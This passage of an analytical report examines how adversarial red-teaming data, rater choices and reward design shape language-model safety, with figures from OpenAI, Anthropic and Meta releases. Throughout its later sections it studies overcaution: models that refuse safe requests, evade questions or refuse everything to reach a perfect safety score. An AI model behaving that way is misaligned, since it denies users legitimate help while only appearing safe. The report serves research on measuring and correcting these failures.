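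Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and this difference affected the trained models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and there was a similar gap of 0.046 between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings.

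The way the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority verdict | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

The amount of data probably explains part of this. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so keeping only unanimous cases would leave around 260 of the 1,761. But averaging the ratings reduced toxicity considerably more than using one person's rating, even though both leave one rating per response. That is good evidence that disagreement contains useful information about how bad a response is, at least for toxicity.

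GPT-4o-mini scored the results, and its toxicity ratings may match one group's judgments more closely than another's, so the results don't show that women or liberals make better raters. Ali and colleagues found that its ratings agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, and the remaining disagreement could easily account for an effect of 0.035.

The results may also depend on the training method. When the researchers trained models for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by only 0.020 on the same data. The other recent experiments also used DPO, so their findings may not fully apply to models trained against reward models.

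All of these raters were laypeople. To measure what domain experts add, a developer could have clinicians and crowdworkers rate the same responses, train a reward model on each set of ratings, and then train the same policy model against each reward model. None of the experiments here made this comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, that learned from expert annotators' comparisons of responses to adversarial prompts. Having laypeople judge the same pairs would provide the lay ratings needed for such a test.

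Anyone running such a test would also have to choose what to ask the experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares 26,804 choices between medical responses with more than 376,000 ratings on specific criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. More than 736 clinicians took part, choosing between responses without knowing which model had written them. The study concludes that their preferences were a poor guide to safety. It did not train any models, but it suggests that a reward model built from clinicians' overall preferences could favour responses that clinicians consider less safe. Replacing crowdworkers with experts might achieve little unless the developer also asks the experts directly about safety.

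### From small experiments to current models

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that adversarial data has an effect. Sparrow's experiment provides the strongest evidence because people judged the results, and Llama 2's shows that the effect grew steadily with more data. The size of the effect in a current model is much less certain.

The older experiments began with models that had little or no safety training, and Saha and colleagues removed it from theirs. A model that already refuses most dangerous requests has less room to improve, and its remaining failures may differ in kind. Saha and colleagues warn that their method may perform differently on models that already have safety training.

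Experiments this size are also too small to detect changes in rare failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 8% to 4%, a researcher needs about 550 conversations with each model. Detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 with each. Paying people to hold and judge that many conversations is impractical, so researchers use adversarial prompts that make failures common enough to count. They then have to estimate the effect on everyday use separately.

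## Before-and-after reports from released models

When a company replaces one model with another, it often reports how much less often the new model gives dangerous answers. These reports cover models that people actually use, and some draw on real conversations, so they avoid the main weakness of small experiments. But companies rarely change one thing at a time. A new release may have a different base model, more training data of every kind, and a new *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation. A before-and-after figure can therefore show that the new model did better on a particular test, and sometimes that users received fewer bad answers, but not whether adversarial prompts or expert ratings were responsible.

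The policy that defines a bad answer may also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model less often suggests holding ice cubes as a substitute for self-harm. Reviewers list this as an improvement, and Anthropic calls the ice-cube method clinically contested. Under a policy that recommended ice cubes, the same change would count as a decline.

### GPT-4 and Llama 2

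In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed OpenAI's policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice. The two improvements may be closer in size than they look, because 82% is a fall in failures and 29% is a rise in successes. For example, if GPT-3.5 had followed the policy on 70% of sensitive requests, a 29% rise would bring GPT-4 to about 90%, and its failures would fall by two-thirds.

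Both figures reflect several changes made at once. GPT-4 had a new, more capable base model, and OpenAI had also added expert red-teaming, boundary prompts and a rubric grader. A more capable model may recognise disguised requests more easily even with the same safety training. It may also give more dangerous answers when it fails, which a count of failures would not measure.

Meta's figures for Llama 2 compare successive versions within one model family, so fewer things changed between measurements. Touvron and colleagues had experts attack each new internal version and counted the prompts per person per hour that drew a violating response. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the count fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining, or from about one successful prompt every half hour to less than one every two hours.

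This measure is useful because attackers could look for failures that Meta had not already fixed. But it also depends on the attackers. The model will look less safe than it is if they get better with practice, and safer than it is if they run out of ideas. Touvron and colleagues don't say how many people took part in each round or whether the same people returned.

Meta also reran the prompts that had succeeded in the previous exercise, and new versions resisted an average of 90% of them. This test is easier because Meta used data from these exercises in training. If the fall from 1.8 to 0.45 took three rounds of retraining, the rate at which people found new successful prompts fell by only about 37% per round. Retraining apparently protected against known attacks far better than against new ones.

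### The October 2025 update to ChatGPT

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, to improve its answers to people in distress. The update covered three subjects: mental health (psychosis, mania and delusions), self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance. Emotional reliance means an attachment to the model that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. For each subject, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing the signs of a sensitive conversation and how the model should respond.

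OpenAI then measured the results in three ways. Clinicians rated responses from the new model and from GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the new model and the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject. OpenAI also estimated how often the model fell short in real conversations.

| Measure | Mental health | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
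| Clinicians: fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Automated grader: compliant responses, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Automated grader: resulting fall in failures | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Production traffic: estimated fall in failures since August | 65% | 65% | 80% |

The third row converts the automated scores so that they can be compared with the others. On mental health, failures fell from 73% of responses to 8%, a reduction of 89%. On self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%.

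All nine comparisons favour the new model. The clinicians' ratings matter most because people made them, but they are less precise than they look. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, about the total number of responses the clinicians rated, so each n probably counts the responses from all the models together. If half of the 677 mental health responses came from each model and the clinicians disliked half of GPT-4o's, the 95% interval around the 39% reduction would run from about 26% to 50%. If they disliked only a fifth of GPT-4o's, it would run from about 13% to 57%. Either way the new model is better than GPT-4o, but the ratings are too imprecise to establish which of the three subjects improved most.

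### Why the three measures disagree

The different baselines probably don't explain why the clinicians found smaller improvements. GPT-4o is older than the August GPT-5, and if the August model was already somewhat safer, the October model should have had a larger lead over GPT-4o than over the August version. The baseline alone could reconcile the mental health figures only if GPT-4o would have failed about 13% of the automated test cases, compared with 73% for the August GPT-5, which seems unlikely.

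Disagreement among the clinicians could explain part of the gap. Their rate of agreement is consistent with each being wrong on about 15% of responses. Suppose the true share of bad responses fell from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%. With random errors at that rate, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of 49%.

The choice of test cases probably inflated the improvement measured by the automated tests. OpenAI picked conversations likely to draw out undesired responses and built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally safe models each failed on 10% of prompts but shared only half of those failures, a test made up of the older model's failures would give the older model a failure rate of 100% and the newer one 50%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, and the same caution applies to the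 reductions in those rates.

The automated grader also scored responses against the taxonomies that OpenAI had used to teach the model. A high score therefore shows that the model learned to follow the taxonomies, but not that clinicians would approve of its responses. The clinicians' own judgements are a better check, though not fully independent, because clinicians from the same network had advised on the approach. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the raters knew which model had written each response.

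Production traffic is closest to what users experience, but conversations that suggest psychosis or mania are hard to find in it. OpenAI estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of either. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would catch 90 real cases and produce about 1,000 false positives, so more than nine-tenths of the flagged messages would be irrelevant. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially.

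For self-harm, OpenAI links the 65% reduction to "additional safeguards and the improved model." It had also begun rerouting some sensitive conversations to safer models, so training may account for only part of the improvement.

The production figures are also only relative. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so if the share held steady, this would be about 1.35 million people a week. If 5% of them had received a bad response before the update, a 65% reduction would still leave about 24,000 a week. The 5% is only an illustration, because OpenAI hasn't published the actual rate.

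### Side effects and repeated measurements

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October models on a wider range of tests. Nine categories, including hate, sexual content and help with crimes, lie outside the update's three subjects. They serve as a rough comparison group, since any general change in the model should affect them too. Failures fell in eight of the nine, typically by about a quarter. Failures on mental health and emotional reliance fell by 90% and 95%, so the targeted work probably had a large effect of its own. However, the August model scored very low on these two new tests, which left more room for improvement.

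The evidence for a targeted effect on self-harm is weaker. In the addendum, failures fell by 47% in conversations expressing intent to self-harm and by 44% in requests for instructions. They fell more, by 56% and 58%, in the two categories of sexual content, which the update did not target.

A few results got worse. On SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. The fall in accuracy could be due to chance, but with that many questions the rise in hallucinations probably isn't. Safety training may not have caused this rise, since the addendum doesn't separate its effects from those of other changes to the model. The extremism score also fell, from 0.933 to 0.925.

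Neither the announcement nor the addendum reports over-refusal, a serious omission for this kind of update. A model could score well on the difficult conversations by treating every gloomy message as an emergency. Real emergencies are rare, so even a small tendency to do this would affect many people. If the model mistook 0.1% of ordinary messages for signs of psychosis or mania, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

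Sixteen days later, OpenAI published another set of scores for the same two models in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), and some of the earlier findings changed. A score of 1 in the addendum's table means the grader found no disallowed responses.

| Test | August to October, as published in October | August to October, as published in November | GPT-5.1 Instant |
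|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 to 0.926 | 0.251 to 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 to 0.976 | 0.688 to 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 to 0.933 | 0.893 to 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 to 0.890 | 0.858 to 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Extremism | 0.933 to 0.925 | 0.922 to 0.978 | 0.989 |

This time the extremism score rose instead of falling, and the improvement in conversations about self-harm intent disappeared. The large gains on mental health and emotional reliance remained. A change of a few points on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence, and much easier to dismiss than a change of 30 or more points.

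The November scores also suggest that the mental health gain came from targeted training rather than general ability. GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, scored 0.466 on the same test, about half the October model's score.

### Later versions of ChatGPT

GPT-5.1 Instant came out less than six weeks after the October model and lost some of that model's gains. Failures roughly doubled on the mental health test, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and roughly quadrupled on the emotional reliance test, from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI called the declines in both scores slight, which understates the rise in failures. The new model still did far better than the August version on both tests.

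OpenAI also compared the models in A/B tests, which give different groups of users the old and new versions at the same time. This is better than comparing traffic before and after a release, because the mix of users and the measuring system stay the same. But bad responses are so rare that small A/B tests have wide margins of error.

On mental health, the A/B tests suggested a slight improvement in GPT-5.1 Instant, with low statistical confidence, while the test of difficult conversations showed a decline. On emotional reliance, the A/B tests showed an improvement in GPT-5.1 Thinking with high confidence, but its score on the difficult test dropped from 0.812 to 0.785. OpenAI explains that the difficult conversations are typically very long and contain bad responses from earlier models. They test whether a model can recover from a conversation that has already gone wrong, which may have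 little to do with how it handles an ordinary one. Williams and colleagues found a similar mismatch between results on tests built from old failures and results on real traffic.

Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* relays OpenAI's statement that the next release, GPT-5.2, scored better on all three subjects. In May 2026, OpenAI worked on risks that become clear only gradually, such as an ordinary-looking request from someone who had hinted at suicide much earlier. It changed its policies and training with help from mental health experts. It also introduced *safety summaries*, short notes that carry relevant warnings from one conversation to another.

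OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports these improvements in safe responses on difficult simulated cases:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These percentages measure increases in safe responses, so they aren't comparable with the reductions in failures that OpenAI reported in October. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but a safe-response rate can't exceed 100%, so a 50% relative increase is possible only from a rate of about 67% or less. The earlier system must therefore have failed in at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm cases. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, it must have failed in at least half.

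That rate is surprisingly high, given that OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations the previous October. The tests were evidently different. Both used difficult cases, and a company can always write harder ones, so a high score on such a test doesn't mean the problem is solved.

The May update also included some evidence about side effects. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses written with and without safety summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary responses noticeably worse, but it doesn't test the changes in training. The model could also have overreacted in a few conversations without affecting the average preference much.

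By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting over-refusal alongside safety. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely its models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. Astra did better on this combination than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental caveats. It also matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation of challenging prompts. OpenAI ran these evaluations without the surrounding safeguards in its products, so the results are better evidence about the model itself than the October production figures were.

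These scores still don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Astra also differs from its predecessors in its pre-training data and in how OpenAI graded it during reinforcement learning. They also can't be combined with the 2025 scores to measure total progress. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores from different system cards because it keeps changing its policies, graders and test data. It also revised Astra's HealthBench results nineteen days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the test.

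### Claude with and without a system prompt

Anthropic tests its models with and without the system prompt used on claude.ai, its consumer product. Anthropic says that testing without the prompt gives a clearer view of a model's underlying tendencies. With both sets of results, readers can separate changes in the model from changes in its instructions, at least roughly.

Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. It also ran longer conversations in which another Claude model played a user at risk of suicide or self-harm, following a description written by Anthropic's policy experts.

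| Test | Fable 5 alone | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5 on claude.ai | Fable 5.1 on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 96.94% | 94.67% | 99.54% | 99.53% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.01% | 0% | 0.59% | 0.34% |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations handled appropriately throughout | 58% (±14) | 60% (±14) | 100% | 94% (±7) |

On its own, the newer model gave harmful responses to 5.33% of harmful requests, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. On claude.ai there was no difference, so a company that published only those figures would have hidden the underlying model's decline on this test.

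The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful responses by 91% without any retraining, and led the model to refuse only 0.34% of harmless requests. ChatGPT's failures on the automated mental health test fell by about the same proportion in October 2025. The tests are too different to show that a prompt works as well as training, but the Fable 5.1 result shows how much a company can change its scores by rewriting instructions between releases.

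This differs from Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which examples of good behaviour in the prompt gave no measurable protection against crowdworkers. Modern models are probably much better at following written instructions. But developers who build on Claude through Anthropic's API don't get the claude.ai prompt, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

Long conversations are still much harder than single messages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, but handled only 60% of the longer conversations appropriately from start to finish. Part of the gap comes from the stricter standard, since one poor reply fails a whole conversation. Five recent Claude models scored between 54% and 69% on the longer conversations, with margins of error of 9 to 14 points for most of them,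 so the test can't reliably rank them.

Anthropic has also used the system prompt on claude.ai to address problems found late. When it released Fable 5, it reported some regressions on suicide and self-harm and said that updates to the system prompt had largely fixed them. Before Fable 5.1 was released, policy experts noticed that the model sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope, even while discouraging it. Anthropic changed the prompt again, which partly solved the problem. It announced another version of the model, Fable 5.2, in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

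Anthropic still pays crowdworkers to choose between responses, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, but its results don't show how much that work contributes. The results also depend on what graders count as a failure. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and another recent model, Claude Opus 5, on harmful requests came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for an injection, then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counted many such responses as failures, including ones that discouraged drug use. A clinician who works with people who inject drugs might consider some of these responses better than a refusal.

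## Evasive answers, over-refusal and the cost to helpfulness

A model can easily score well on safety by refusing. Evasion and over-refusal come largely from how developers collect ratings and turn them into rewards, and most remedies change one of those steps.

### How ratings teach a model to avoid the question

Bai and colleagues' early models, from 2022, recommended therapy to mildly unhappy users. They concluded that they had optimised too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. The policy model's responses to red-team prompts scored near the top of the range in the preference model's training data, but its scores on ordinary requests were unremarkable. It therefore had much more room to improve in helpfulness than in harmlessness.

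The instructions to raters made this worse. Red-team crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn, so conversations deteriorated as they went on, and the data contained few good replies to someone who persists with a harmful request.

Suppose someone asks for help taking revenge on a former partner. A good response might decline, explain what could go wrong and try to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". If neither response in a pair comes close to doing this, "I can't answer that" will usually be the less harmful of the two, and training will reinforce it.

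Adding more helpfulness prompts to reinforcement learning was a partial fix. Anthropic also planned to have crowdworkers pick the best response instead of the worst, but in early trials, workers who had to provoke harm and also reward harmless responses sometimes got confused and made labelling errors.

OpenAI later produced a more extreme case by accident. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy model that refused every safe prompt in the test, and so achieved a perfect safety score. Annotators had collected four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7, but their instructions did not say how often the responses to a safe prompt should include a refusal, and only a third of the safe prompts had one. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many refusals rated good as rated bad.

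A reward model that scored responses only on whether they were refusals would fit such data best by predicting that the refusal wins 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would score refusals ln 3, or about 1.1 points, higher. The actual reward model was less crude and gave refusals of safe prompts almost the same score as helpful answers, but that was still enough for the policy model to learn to refuse everything.

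The safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data. To correct them, the researchers replaced one imperfect response to each safe prompt with a refusal, so that the reward model would train on comparisons that ranked the refusal below a better answer. The next policy model no longer refused everything. This is fairly direct evidence that a small gap in the instructions to raters can cause severe over-refusal, even when the raters follow them well.

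### Two goals in one reward model

Balanced data does not remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, though Anthropic found that larger preference models were more robust to a mixture of the two kinds of data. Giving harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

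In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined the conflict in more detail by training 54 reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons. They trained six small base models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, repeating each combination from three random starting points. They then tested whether the reward models scored the better response higher, partly on pairs from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous and unsafe questions that resemble them.

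| Test | Correct choice | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 5.76% | 91.36% | 63.91% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refuse | 98.67% | 11.51% | 86.08% |
| Offensive requests | Refuse | 99.00% | 18.67% | 87.00% |
| Dangerous requests | Refuse | 95.78% | 0.22% | 41.56% |

The harmlessness-only models preferred a refusal almost regardless of the question. Their two XSTest scores average 52%, and those of the helpfulness-only models average 51%, about what a model would get by always preferring refusals or always preferring answers. The mixed models average 75%, so they had at least partly learned to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. But on dangerous requests they preferred the refusal only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. Policy models trained against the mixed models could both refuse safe questions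 and answer dangerous ones.

Tanwar and Atanasova also calculated how much of the specialists' ability the mixed models kept. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got about 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This measure exaggerates the loss, because two specialists that always give opposite answers will between them get every item right, even if neither has any skill at the task.

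To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. They then switched these neurons off:

- Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness-only model lost an average of 12 points on harmlessness tasks. On safe XSTest prompts, its accuracy rose from about 6% to 33%.
- Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness-only model lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks.

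So the neurons that support one goal often work against the other. The two sets also overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off those specific to one goal lowered them by at most 1.2. Part of this difference may be due to the number of neurons switched off, because an overlap of that size makes the shared group about twice as large as either of the others.

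Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. The two specialists' activity tended to push the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, but there was hardly any pattern on helpfulness tasks. They conclude that the two goals compete for the same neurons. That conclusion is plausible for safety judgements but poorly supported elsewhere.

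All 54 models were small, and Anthropic's results suggest that larger ones suffer less from mixing. The comparisons came from a single dataset, whose raters were asked to pick the more harmful response, so some of the preference for refusals may come from those instructions. The researchers did not train any policy models, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

### Counting refusals of safe requests

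The *false refusal rate*, or over-refusal rate, is the share of safe requests that a model refuses. It depends heavily on which safe requests the test includes, since almost any model will answer a request for a pancake recipe. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as how to kill a person. The unsafe questions help identify models that achieve a low false refusal rate by answering everything.

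Two people classified each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A typical partial refusal stated that the model could not encourage harmful activities, then suggested ways to kill time at an airport. The table lists full refusals first and partial refusals second.

| Model | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) with its original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
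| Llama 2 (70B) without a system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B without a system prompt | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt performed best of these models on unsafe prompts but by far the worst on safe ones. Meta had found that Llama 2 rarely refused ordinary requests, which is compatible with these results because few ordinary requests sound dangerous. Meta later dropped the system prompt, partly in response to an early version of this study.

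Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to individual words. Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, even though its refusal mentioned that the killing was in a game. If words like "kill" appeared mostly in dangerous prompts during safety training, a model could learn to refuse any prompt containing them. The researchers could not check this because Meta had not published the training data. The explanation fits the way developers collect adversarial prompts, and it is a good reason to also train on harmless prompts that closely resemble the dangerous ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

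XSTest measures refusals better than it measures evasion. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate or irrelevant, so a vague answer could pass. Automated grading is even less reliable. GPT-4 labelled 5.6% of Llama 2's responses to safe prompts as partial refusals, while human graders labelled 21.6% that way. A simpler method that searched for standard phrases counted condolences for a dead hamster as a refusal because they began with "I'm sorry". The test also consists of short, single questions in English, so a good score is weak evidence about long conversations or other languages.

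### Reading the two rates together

Developers gradually began to publish both violation rates and false refusal rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) treats false refusals as a necessary check on violation rates. For Llama 3, Meta added borderline prompts to its safety data and adjusted the mix while watching both rates. Its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to become comparably safe, and their false refusals were harder to keep low. The largest Llama 3 model had a much lower violation rate than a competing open model but refused more safe requests. Meta measured this on private tests with anonymised competitors, so outsiders can't reproduce the comparison.

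OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) shows how much a safety score can hide. On requests that combined text with an image, the scores were:

| Model | Unsafe requests handled safely | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 48% |
| o1 | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4.5 | 99% | 31% |

GPT-4.5 was 3 percentage points safer than o1 but refused 69% of the harmless requests, compared with o1's 4%. Few users would accept that tradeoff. GPT-4.5 answered 85% of XSTest's safe, text-only prompts, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 92% for o1.

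A model need not give up one goal to achieve the other. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless requests that look dangerous:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
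| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. But with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The result doesn't show that a developer can make a given model safer without making it refuse more often, since these models differ in far more than their safety training. A language model judged the responses, and verdicts on harmful answers varied considerably with the choice of judge.

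Over-refusal can also affect some groups more than others, which an overall refusal rate would not show. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

OpenAI's reported results for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1, both current models, suggest that leading developers have made progress on over-refusal, although the companies chose the prompts themselves.

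### Asking for an explanation instead of silence

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's next attempt to fix evasion, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a model that declines harmful requests but always engages with the user and explains its objections. They blamed the earlier models' evasiveness on crowdworkers, who had rewarded it. After one objectionable question, those models could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

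The new method kept the red-team prompts but replaced people's harmlessness ratings with a model's judgements, guided by 16 short written principles. It had two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered adversarial prompts, criticised its own answers according to a principle, and rewrote them. Anthropic then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.
2. That model wrote pairs of responses, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. Anthropic trained a preference model on these choices, along with people's helpfulness ratings, and used it for reinforcement learning.

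The rewritten answers in the first stage give the model examples of good responses to harmful requests, which the earlier data lacked.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness ratings, and about as helpful. *Constitutional AI* describes them as "virtually never evasive". But the comparison favoured the new method, because Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the older models had learned from ratings collected without that instruction. Training the older models on ratings collected with the new instruction might have produced some of the same improvement, but the experiment did not test this.

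When crowdworkers compared models for harmlessness under the new instruction, the older kind of model did worse as its training continued, even though a separate measure of absolute harm showed it becoming less harmful. Anthropic suspected that the model was becoming more evasive and that crowdworkers were now penalising evasiveness.

With too much training, the new models became harsh towards users or added stock reassurances. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea at length and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and making the feedback model's preferences less extreme both seemed to help, but Anthropic judged the improvements by reading samples and did not measure them.

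### Rules that penalise needless refusals

OpenAI's rule-based rewards give the developer more detailed control. As with GPT-4's rubric grader, a language model judges each response, but it checks for one specific behaviour at a time, such as refusing, apologising or criticising the user. Written rules then rank the possible combinations of behaviours. If a prompt is safe, a helpful answer ranks above a refusal. If the user asks for criminal advice, a brief, polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and any response with forbidden content ranks last.

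The reward adds these judgements to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is mainly the estimated probability that one statement about the response is true, and each w is a weight. To find the weights, the researchers generated four responses of known quality to each prompt and minimised this penalty for every pair:

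penalty = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a forbidden answer at 2.0 and a polite refusal at 0.5. The penalty reaches zero only when the rules add at least 2.5 more to the refusal's score than to the forbidden answer's, which puts the refusal at least one point ahead. The researchers needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

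Mu and colleagues compared three large models. One was trained only on helpfulness data, the second also on human safety ratings, and the third with rule-based rewards. The second model used the corrected version of the data that had led to universal refusal. Members of the research team judged the responses in the first two columns without knowing which model had written them. An automated grader judged those in the other two, including responses to unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

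| Safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe WildChat prompts handled safely | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64% | 98.13% | 69.34% | 99.5% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.70% | 99.82% | 95.5% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 96.03% | 99.5% |

Rule-based rewards reduced refusals of safe prompts from 15.3% to 3.0%, but they also increased the number of dangerous answers. On WildChat, 3.97% of responses contained forbidden content, compared with 0.18% for the model trained on human ratings. The gap was smaller when measured with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, at 4.81% against 1.24%. Mu and colleagues describe the safety of the two methods as comparable, which seems generous when the rule-based model failed about four times as often even by Llama Guard 2's measure.

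The main result is an F1 score, an average of the first two columns that drops sharply if either is low. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and human ratings 91.7. But the model with no safety training scored 95.8, higher than human ratings, even though it gave forbidden content in nearly a third of its WildChat responses. The F1 score weights a needless refusal the same as a dangerous answer, which few developers would accept for questions about weapons or suicide.

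In a further experiment, the researchers added the rules to a reward model trained on human safety ratings, and over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points. This suggests that a developer that has already paid for expert ratings can keep them and use rules to correct a side effect that is easy to describe. However, the rules need a capable grader. The largest grader judged the individual statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, and policy models trained with smaller graders refused more safe prompts.

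### Rewarding a safe partial answer

Some requests can't be clearly classified as safe or unsafe. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two questions that ask for the same technical details about remotely igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the neutrally worded question in full and refused the blunter one. Its decision depended on the user's apparent intent, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

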